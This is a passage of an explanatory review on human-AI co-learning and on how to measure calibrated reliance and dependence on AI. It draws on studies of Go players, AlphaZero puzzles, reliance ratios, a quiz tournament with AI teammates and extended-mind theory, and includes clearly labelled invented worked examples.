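In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025), two cybersecurity experts used this approach to classify 6,651 messages from a hacker forum. Detection became more accurate over time. The experts' concept maps, which are diagrams of how they understood a hacker's capabilities, intent and behaviour, also improved.

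The maps are useful evidence because they reflect what the experts themselves learned, whereas a rise in detection accuracy could come from either the experts or the model. But the study had only two experts, and anyone who reads thousands of hackers' messages is likely to learn something about hackers. Showing that working with the model helped would require a comparison with experts who read the same messages without it. Better maps also do not guarantee that the experts can detect threats on their own more accurately than before.

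*Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing each partner separately. The researchers were interested in whether collaboration improves what the person and the AI can each do alone afterwards. In three online experiments, participants and an AI classified emotions. The researchers chose conditions in which both were moderately and about equally accurate, so each had something to learn from the other.

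Lu and colleagues describe their result as the first empirical evidence of effective co-learning within human-AI collaboration. They found that it does not happen spontaneously. How the AI gave feedback and how the work was organised affected human and AI learning unequally, and could harm both. The effects depended on participants' cognitive reflection, their tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Designers therefore cannot assume that an arrangement that helps the AI learn will also help the person, or that it will help everyone equally.

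The positive result depends on the partners having similar ability and making different mistakes, so that they can correct each other. These conditions may be hard to find elsewhere. If the AI is much better at the task, its errors are rarer and the person is less likely to notice them, so the person's corrections help it less. It can still learn about the person, including their preferences and usual mistakes.

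### Learning from much stronger programs

Programs have been far stronger than people at Go and chess for years, and in these studies people learn from the programs but not the reverse. The Go program AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether human play had changed.

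The researchers used another superhuman program to judge the moves. They generated 58 billion alternative game patterns and compared the chances of winning after the human moves with the chances after the program's choices, according to *Unleashing human potential*, City University of Hong Kong's account of the study. For example, if the program's preferred move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 49 percent, the player has given up three percentage points. Repeating this across the record lets the researchers compare players from different decades without relying on who beat whom.

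Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and that the improvement was associated with more moves not found in the historical record. Professionals play official games without computer help, so the study measures their unaided performance in real competition. It also covers a much longer period than any laboratory experiment.

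The study has no comparison group. Strong programs became available to the whole profession within a few years, so other changes in how players train could explain part of the improvement, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" decisions. Players can also score higher in the opening by memorising the moves the program rates highest, even if they don't understand those moves or couldn't find good ones in an unfamiliar position.

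Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which looked for ideas that people could learn from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for patterns that affected its choice of moves, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. They then turned these patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

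The grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They did better on the final set, and recalling the earlier solutions would not have been enough because the positions were new. But only four players took part. The researchers also compared each player with their own earlier score, so practice with this kind of puzzle may account for some of the gain.

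Neither study shows co-evolution in a team, since AlphaZero did not change in response to the grandmasters and the Go study did not examine whether any program learned from the professionals' new moves. But both show that people can benefit from an AI that never adapts to them, even people who are already among the best in the world. For a person's own development, what the AI reveals about its solutions may matter more than whether it learns from that person.

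### An experiment that could settle the question

Moghaddam and Alipour set out the minimum for an adequate test. The same partners must work together repeatedly. In every episode, researchers must compare the team with whichever partner does better alone. They must also track how people's reliance on the AI changes over time. In the imagined factory, this would mean comparing the shared aisle with both an aisle without robots and a fully autonomous one, and recording whether the new operator gets faster.

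An experiment could separate the person's learning from the AI's by varying whether each keeps its experience from earlier sessions. Some people would work with the same AI for 30 sessions, and others with an AI that the researchers reset before each session. In two further conditions, a new person would take part in each session, with or without a reset. The table shows invented percentages of tasks completed in the last session.

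| | AI keeps what it has learned | AI starts afresh each session |
|---|---|---|
| Same person throughout | 82 | 68 |
| New person each session | 70 | 60 |

The person's experience adds 68 − 60 = 8 points when the AI starts fresh and 82 − 70 = 12 points when the AI keeps what it has learned. The extra 4 points are what the partners gain from learning together, beyond the sum of what each gains from learning separately. If the extra were zero, the team would still improve, but no more than if the two had learned independently.

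This extra gain is much harder to detect than overall improvement. If scores vary by about 15 points from team to team, the researchers would need about 25 teams in each of the two conditions to have a four in five chance of detecting the 12-point difference. For the same chance of detecting the 4-point extra gain, they would need about 440 teams in each of the four conditions, because the gain is smaller and is affected by random variation in all four averages. Scoring each team on many tasks would make the averages more precise and reduce these numbers, but a group of 22 would probably still be too small.

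The table covers only team performance, so the researchers would also have to test the person and the AI separately on comparable new tasks. They would test both before the first session and at intervals during the study, and test the person again some weeks after it ends. They would also need a comparison group that practises without an AI for the same number of hours. If the solo scores of people who worked with the AI rise from 50 to 62 percent, and those of people who practised without it rise from 50 to 66, working with the AI has held the first group back by four points even though they improved.

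Some of what partners learn is useful only with each other. The researchers could measure this by having people swap AI partners at the end. If the teams' results fall after the swap while everyone's individual scores stay the same, the lost performance came from knowledge of a particular partner. That knowledge is valuable in a long collaboration, but the person cannot take it to another job or AI.

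The person and the AI cannot always be tested separately. Orange's *Co-adaptation* describes prostheses and brain-machine interfaces in which an algorithm translates signals from the body into commands. Designers used to fix the translation after an initial calibration, but newer devices recalibrate during use, while the user is also learning which muscle contractions produce which movements. If control improves, the algorithm may have got better at reading the signals, or the user may have got better at producing them. Someone with a prosthetic hand cannot do the task without the device, so researchers could instead freeze copies of the algorithm at different stages and have the user try each one. If the user had better control with the earliest copy than they did at the start, that would be evidence that they had learned.

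The same method would help with coding agents if the developer kept the underlying model fixed throughout the study. A company that releases several versions a day has little reason to do this for its main product. Researchers could control the version by running an open model themselves, though it might be outdated by the time they finished. If the developer replaced the model during the study, researchers would have to test the old and new versions, each with and without the person's stored notes, to separate the effect of the update from that of the notes.

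## What is calibrated reliance, and how is it measured?

Even when a person and an AI learn from each other, the team benefits only if the person acts on the AI's output in the right cases. Lee and See argue that trust, the attitude behind this choice, should match what the system can do. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the system's capability, can lead people to leave it tasks it will get wrong, while distrust, which is trust that falls short, can lead them to turn down useful help.

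Lee and See call this match calibration, and they add two requirements. The first is resolution, which means that trust should distinguish between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. The second is that trust should be specific to the function and the time. A programmer might trust a coding agent to write tests but not to change a database, and might check both kinds of work more closely in the week after a new model release.

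People's stated trust in an AI system only partly predicts how they will behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust and their tendency to follow the system's recommendations, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for the others. Researchers therefore have to observe people's behaviour to find out whether their reliance is calibrated.

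### Why agreement with the AI is not enough

The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person's final decision matches the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on calibrated reliance, which most researchers call appropriate reliance. Eight of the experiments reported this agreement rate, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so a person who accepts all advice has an agreement rate of 100 percent whether the AI is good or bad.

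Counting agreement separately for right and wrong advice helps, but a doctor who gives the same correct diagnosis as an AI may not have relied on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore has people decide twice, before and after they see the advice. The first decision shows whether bad advice led the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have been wrong anyway.

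Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and define two ratios for the others:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

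A low value of the first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low value of the second indicates overreliance.

Suppose Ruth and Tom each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, then see advice from the same AI and can change their answers. For each of them, the first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the person is right on 10. Ruth and Tom would therefore each score 70 alone, and the AI would score 80. Neither of them changes an answer that matches the AI's.

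| | Ruth | Tom | Always following the AI | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Holds firm when only the person is right | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 91 | 85 | 100 | 90 |
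| Final answers that are right | 79 | 83 | 80 | 90 |

Ruth agrees with the AI more often than Tom does but gets fewer answers right. She would have done better if she had accepted every AI answer. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine how many answers a person gets right, since someone who matched the AI in 85 cases, as Tom did, could have scored anything from 65 to 85.

Whether a team beats the AI depends on the two ratios and on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. The answers that the person rescues from bad advice must outnumber the good advice that they reject:

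relative self-reliance × cases where only the person is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI is right.

Ruth corrects 4 of the AI's wrong answers but rejects 5 of its right ones, so she scores 79 to the AI's 80. Tom corrects 9 and rejects 6, so he scores 83. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, so the same pair of ratios can be appropriate for one task and not for another.

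### Reading the two ratios together

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. Relative AI reliance was 30 percent without the highlighting and 39 percent with it, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70 percent. Neither group did significantly better with advice than without it.

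In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants without highlighting seem to have changed their minds at nearly the same rate whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in 30 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. Their high self-reliance is therefore probably not a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. With highlighting, the two rates were 39 and 31 percent, so these participants were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. A person who hardly ever changes an answer will always have high relative self-reliance, and only the other ratio shows that they also reject correct advice.

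Other experiments show why a single score can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that pointed to features of the case. But the explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percent compared with no explanation. A researcher who measured only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples and missed the drop in self-reliance.

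In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode about 40 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 38 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When an AI is usually right, people can raise this kind of score just by following its advice more often.

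### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Ruth might be following the AI too often, or she might be following it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two mistakes. It defines reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the more likely one.

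The comparison needs four scores. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score and *B* is the person's actual score. *Rᵐ* is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. Δ is the amount by which *R* exceeds the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / Δ

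If perfect selection is possible in the worked case, *R* is 90 and Δ is 90 − 80 = 10. Ruth sides with the AI in 21 of the 30 disagreements, 15 where it is right and 6 where it is wrong. Someone who sided with it 21 times but chose the cases as well as possible would score 89. Ruth's reliance loss is therefore 0.1 and her discrimination loss is 1.0. The table expresses these losses as numbers of correct answers.

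| | Ruth | Tom | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements settled in the AI's favour (ideal: 67 percent) | 70 percent | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Answers lost by following too often or too seldom | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Answers lost by following in the wrong cases | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total below perfect selection | 11 | 7 | 10 |

Ruth needs a way to recognise the AI's mistakes. Advice to trust it less would do little for her, because the amount she relies on it is already close to ideal. Tom recognises its mistakes well and should defer to it more often.

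Guo and colleagues found Ruth's pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and others, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had limited their gains when the AI explained its answers. People did rely on the AI too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

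The same method can show that an experiment had no chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them.

Discrimination loss can arise because a person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or their own. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the second kind of misjudgment with 249 people who solved logic problems. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their real level helped this group, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards. The researchers suggest that some of these people came to see themselves as superior to the AI. In this experiment, underestimating oneself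 was associated with more appropriate reliance and better performance, so a more accurate view of one's own ability does not always improve reliance.

### Bad luck and missing first answers

The two ratios depend only on outcomes, so they can count a good decision as a mistake. Suppose the 30 disagreements in the worked case are of two recognisable kinds. In 18 of them the AI is right 16 times, and in the other 12 the person is right 8 times. If nobody can know more than this in advance, the best policy is to follow the AI in the 18 and keep one's own answer in the 12. Someone who does this scores 60 + 16 + 8 = 84, but accepts wrong advice twice and rejects right advice four times. Both ratios are then 0.80, even though the person has made no avoidable mistake. Tom's 83 is one point below the best score anyone could expect.

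Guo and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it measures people against what they could have known. But that is hard to estimate. When every case is different, the data contain only one outcome for each, and an analysis that treats those outcomes as predictable gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. The three reanalyses used this method for their main results. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analyses with similar cases grouped together, which reduces the hindsight.

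Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can establish whether a human-AI team outperformed its members only after they know the right answers. A patient deciding today whether to accept a diagnosis does not yet know the right answer. They propose treating a team's past results as evidence of how reliable its way of working is, since lucky and unlucky outcomes tend to cancel out over a long record. But the record is informative only while the way of working stays the same, so Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report whether results hold up when the AI is updated.

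They also object that a relative measure doesn't show how much work a gain takes or who benefits from it. Tom has to consider all 100 questions to get three more right than the AI. If each question takes him two minutes, every extra correct answer takes more than an hour of work. That may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting email. A team can also do better on average while making more errors for one group of patients.

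Requiring a first answer creates another difficulty because it changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may be less open to advice, which could explain the low AI reliance in their experiment. In a third reanalysis, Guo and colleagues looked at people who predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to relying on it the right amount, but were slightly worse at telling when it was better than their own. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer, so most of the evidence on calibrated reliance comes from a procedure that may alter reliance. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer instead, using a statistical model of how people decide without advice. That would leave the task unchanged, but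 the model could be wrong about any particular person.

### Long tasks and questions without a right answer

These measures are hardest to apply to the work people now give AI agents. When a coding agent works for an hour, the programmer doesn't write their own version first. They can accept part of the result, ask for changes or stop the agent halfway. The code may also pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied whether people accept or reject advice on questions with a fixed answer, but that work with generative AI often has neither a fixed answer nor a simple choice between accepting and rejecting.

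*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral questions may have no correct answer. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A programmer who likes what a new feature does may be less inclined to check how the agent built it, and a measure based on the final result would miss this.

Researchers could still measure reliance at particular points in a long task. They could plant known errors in some of an agent's changes, then record how many the programmer catches and how much sound work the programmer rejects or needlessly redoes. These two rates would serve the same purpose as the two ratios without requiring a first answer. They would not cover mistakes in the overall plan, which may only become visible weeks later.

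### What changes when people use an AI repeatedly

Most experiments score reliance on one-off decisions. Raees and Papangelis identify a gap in research on how people's reliance and the system's performance change over time. An average can hide these changes. If one person's relative self-reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten sessions and another's falls from 0.9 to 0.5, both may average 0.7, but only the first is learning to recognise the AI's mistakes.

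How quickly people return to an AI after it makes a mistake also matters, and it matters more as the AI improves. Suppose Tom ignores the AI for the next ten questions whenever he sees it fail. On average, he gets 7 of the ten right alone, while the AI would have got 8, so he gets about one fewer right each time than if he had followed the AI. If the AI were right 96 percent of the time, he would get an average of 2.6 fewer right.

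People also have fewer chances to contribute when the AI is better. In the next table, the person still scores 70 alone and is still assumed to keep their own answer in nine out of ten cases where only they are right.

| | AI right in 80 of 100 | AI right in 90 of 100 | AI right in 96 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where only the AI is right | 20 | 25 | 28 |
| Cases where only the person is right | 10 | 5 | 2 |
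| Relative AI reliance needed to beat the AI | above 0.55 | above 0.82 | above 0.94 |
| Questions needed to observe 35 chances to hold firm | 350 | 700 | 1,750 |

With the best of these AIs, a person who wrongly rejects even one in ten pieces of good advice makes the result worse. Self-reliance is also harder to measure with the best AI. A researcher needs roughly 35 chances to observe it to estimate a value of 0.9 to within ten percentage points, and collecting them takes five times as many questions when the AI errs once in 25 answers as when it errs once in five (last row). Rarer errors also make it harder for the person to learn how the AI fails. The table assumes that people remain equally alert when errors become rare, which may be too optimistic.

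### When quiz teams relied on AI

A quiz tournament provides some of the best evidence on reliance over repeated encounters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, as they played 24 games with 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team picked two agents as teammates. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so they had to learn from experience which ones were good.

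The first part of each game tested delegation, meaning whether people let an AI act before seeing what it would do. A moderator read clues that became steadily easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game to prevent wrong interruptions. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

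An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted more often on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together the teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9 percent of the decisions to mute came at the best moment, while 73 percent came too late and 18 percent too early. Some delay is unavoidable, because a team has to see a few wrong answers to know that an AI is unreliable. The early decisions were larger errors, on average almost ten questions before the best moment in a game of twenty. Teams could not reverse them, because muting lasted until the end of the game.

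A muted AI still gave suggestions in the second part of the game, where the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers of their two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final decision. A team could therefore stop relying on an AI's timing and still use its knowledge, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend.

| Source of the answer | Percent right |
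|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8 |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4 |
| The better of the two AIs on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6 |
| Best of all the initial answers, human or AI, picked with hindsight | 81.2 |
| Team's final answer | 81.7 |

The teams scored slightly higher than perfect selection among the initial answers would have. This was possible because their discussions sometimes produced an answer that none of the three had given at first. The two ratios and Guo and colleagues' framework don't cover such cases because they only allow for a person choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

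Errors of reliance were uncommon. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for help, and that wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right. The second figure would be higher if it counted only cases in which an AI disagreed with the team, as relative self-reliance does. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

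Teams got better at this with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 percent over the tournament, with the clearest gains on hard questions. But teams that were good at quizzes were not necessarily good at using AI. One of the strongest teams relied on it too little, one of the weakest too much, and middling teams had the best balance. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the ability to work with an AI differs from the ability to work alone.

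### Can people use the AI's own confidence?

Calibrated reliance would be easier if an AI could indicate when it is likely to be wrong. A person who is 70 percent sure of an answer could then follow the AI whenever its stated confidence was higher. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The scores also have to vary with the difficulty of the question. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a person choose which answers to accept.

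In the quiz tournament, players most needed the AIs' confidence scores when they and the AIs disagreed, but in those cases using the scores to choose an answer did hardly better than chance. This was partly because each agent produced its scores differently. On one question, an agent called RodeRunner gave the wrong chemical element with 93 percent confidence, while another, Magicarp, gave the right one with 87 percent. Players seem to have noticed that the scores were unreliable, since they cited confidence as the reason for only 2.2 percent of their revised answers, compared with 54.8 percent for agreement between the AIs and 35 percent for their own knowledge.

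Agreement between AIs was a better signal, but it could also mislead teams. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more often, over 10 percent of the time. Two AIs can easily make the same mistake, particularly if they use the same underlying model.

The explanations contained more useful information than the scores, but players did not always focus on the features that indicated a correct answer. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Players were drawn more to explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. References to specific clues in the question were among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. In one case, players had given the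 same answer as Magicarp, which reported 95 percent confidence. They correctly switched to the answer of an agent that reported 80 percent confidence because its explanation cited the question.

The agents in the tournament ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger systems have since replaced these, so the near-chance result may not hold for current models. Even better scores may not be enough, because people also have to use them. According to Raees and Papangelis, showing people an AI's uncertainty is one of the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

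## How can useful reliance be told from dependence?

A person can rely on an AI in exactly the right cases and still end up unable to work without it. Scores for single decisions don't measure how a year of sensible delegation affects that person. Testing them without the AI can establish whether they do worse, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether they have lost a skill or are only missing a tool.

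### Why unaided performance is not always the right standard

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. New Scientist gives the example of writing a shopping list, and traces worries about the practice back at least as far as Socrates. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* lists more recent worries, such as that calculators weaken people's arithmetic and search engines their memory. In each case, the concern is that people who use a tool to skip effortful tasks get less of the practice that develops an ability. But offloading also has clear benefits. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite Risko and Gilbert (2016) on how external resources can make a task easier and improve performance. Relying on a list also doesn't necessarily mean a shopper's memory has worsened, even if they forget the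 milk when they lose it.

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that tools can be part of a person's thinking. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers regard the player and the game as a single thinking system, which would become less competent without the button just as it would without part of the player's brain. On this view, performance would drop without the button whether or not using it had changed the player.

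One objection is that people take their brains everywhere but can easily lose their tools. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities a person always carries are of special interest, but reply that the test is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. They add that brains also fail at times, such as during sleep or intoxication. An engineer who always wore a slide rule on their belt could rely on it well enough. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources.

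Theorists of embedded cognition disagree, according to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*. They deny that anything in the environment is literally part of a person's mind. Both views raise much the same practical question, because losing part of one's mind is at least as serious as losing a tool. The question is how often the AI will be unavailable or wrong when the person needs it, and what happens then.

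Clark and Chalmers' best-known example shows why an aid that is wrong deserves as much attention as one that is missing. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook holds some of his beliefs, and they identify four features that make this plausible. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, accepts it automatically, and consciously endorsed it at some point in the past. They consider it debatable whether the last feature is necessary.

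An AI assistant fits this description badly because most of its answers are new to the user, who cannot have endorsed them earlier. Automatic acceptance is also the opposite of calibrated reliance. The more readily people accept what an AI tells them, the more it resembles Otto's notebook, and the less likely they are to notice its mistakes. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into the notebook, but do not answer. The question matters more for an AI assistant because its developer can change it overnight.

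Unaided tests can also measure the wrong thing. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), on high-stakes English tests, points out that academic writing with AI involves evaluating sources, refining prompts and checking output, which a test taken without AI may not cover. A student could do well on such a test and still accept a reference that AI invented. The paper also notes that a score on a task done with AI mixes knowledge of the language with other things, such as familiarity with the tool. People who will normally work with AI may therefore need both kinds of test.

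### Comparing two histories

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues put their proposed comparison of histories into a formula. From a person's state after one history of AI use, it subtracts the state the same person would have reached after a relevant alternative history:

ΔX(τ) = X(Γ, τ) − X(Γᶜ, τ)

Here Γ is the history of interest, Γᶜ is the alternative, and τ is the time since the interaction ended. *X* stands for whichever aspects of the person matter in their role, such as competence, judgement, willingness to rely on AI, awareness of one's own performance, learned biases and practical control. Since nobody can live through both histories, researchers have to compare the averages of similar groups.

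The framework distinguishes four outcomes:

- Appropriation: people have more of a relevant competence after the AI history than after the alternative.
- Preservation: people perform better while they have the AI, and their later competence is practically the same as after the alternative.
- Displacement: people have less of the competence later than they would have had after the alternative.
- Multidimensional transformation, or mixed change: several aspects change at once, perhaps some for the better and others for the worse.

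In an invented example, two firms give some of their analysts the same AI for a year. Each firm also has comparable analysts who never use it.

| Average score | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who used the AI, tested with it | 90 | 90 |
| The same analysts, tested without it | 60 | 60 |
| Comparable analysts who never used it | 58 | 70 |
| Effect of the year with AI on unaided scores | +2 | −10 |

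A test without the AI would give identical results at both firms. Only the comparison group shows that the analysts at Firm B lost something, perhaps because people there learn more by doing the work themselves. The analysts may still have improved during the year, but less than their colleagues.

Firm A's result establishes neither harm nor preservation. To show preservation, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require an equivalence test, in which researchers choose in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the true difference is probably within that margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and individual scores vary by about 15. With 25 analysts in each group, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 9, so a meaningful loss or gain remains possible. With 200 in each group, it runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, which is within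 the margin.

The alternative history can also include AI. Suppose some of Firm B's analysts had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, and later scored 66 unaided. Then 6 of the 10 points that the other users lost would be due to how the AI gave help, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call its interaction policy. A firm deciding whether to buy the AI needs to compare users with people who never used it, while a firm deciding how to set it up needs to compare policies. Order can also matter, since attempting a problem before seeing the answer may leave a person with a different ability than attempting it afterwards.

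A result should state when people were tested, because both the treated group and the comparison group keep changing. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who strongly believed a misconception about psychology. Some talked to an AI that addressed the misconception, while others talked to an AI about something neutral. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group on a 100-point scale, and two months later it was 20.8 points lower. Belief in the first group had risen by only 6 points of the almost 16-point difference, and the rest came from the other group, whose belief had fallen by almost 10 points. These figures assume that, among people with the same condition and earlier answers, those who dropped out did not differ systematically from those who stayed.

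Displacement is not always harmful. If the AI is unavailable for one task in a hundred, the 10-point loss for Firm B's analysts lowers their average by 0.1 points. On the other 99 tasks, they score 20 points more than colleagues who work alone. That average is reassuring only if the task without the AI resembles the others. If the AI tends to fail during a market crash, the analysts lose those 10 points when mistakes are most expensive.

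### What "fluent dependence" measures

Anderson and Zaza (2026), whose proposal Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe, use the term "fluent dependence" for a related problem. People may produce work with AI that meets every criterion without having developed the ability that the work appears to demonstrate. Anderson and Zaza propose giving people paired tasks, one with AI and one without, and looking at the gap:

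gap = score with AI − score without AI

The gap is 90 − 60 = 30 at both firms. Knowing the gap helps anyone who would otherwise treat the 90 as a measure of the analysts' own ability, such as an employer, a licensing body or a teacher. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns researchers that an experiment measuring only the part of a task that AI makes easier may show that scores increased with AI without showing that people became more capable.

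However, the gap does not show what caused it, and it can change even when a person's own ability does not. If a new release raises the analysts' score with AI from 90 to 97, the gap grows from 30 to 37. A small gap can also hide a loss of ability. With a weak AI, people might score 65 with help and 60 without it, while comparable people who never used it score 70. The paired test suits decisions that depend on what someone can do today, such as whether to license them. Deciding whether to change how people use AI requires comparing people with different histories of using it.

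### Five criteria and where they fail

Neither measurement determines which abilities a person should keep. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues don't specify them either, but they describe a goal of "governable dependence", which is dependence that people can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves or develops the abilities the role still requires. At least five criteria could be used to judge whether a case meets this goal, and each fails in some situations.

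Selective use is calibrated reliance kept up over time. A translator might do this for years by giving the AI routine contracts and translating the difficult ones without it. But if the AI becomes better than the translator at nearly everything, selective use means giving it nearly everything, and the translator loses the practice needed to recognise a bad translation. Even though each decision to delegate was right at the time, together they make it harder for the translator to judge what to delegate next.

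Requiring people to keep the skills their role needs would rule this out as long as the translator is responsible for reviewing the AI's work. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that people can delegate some functions with little consequence, but those who have to interpret, challenge, supervise or take over from an AI must remain able to do so. However, employers define roles and can change them. If an insurance company reduces its claims assessors' work to approving an AI's decisions, the assessors will still meet the requirement, because their role now needs almost no skill. They may not notice what they have lost until they look for another job.

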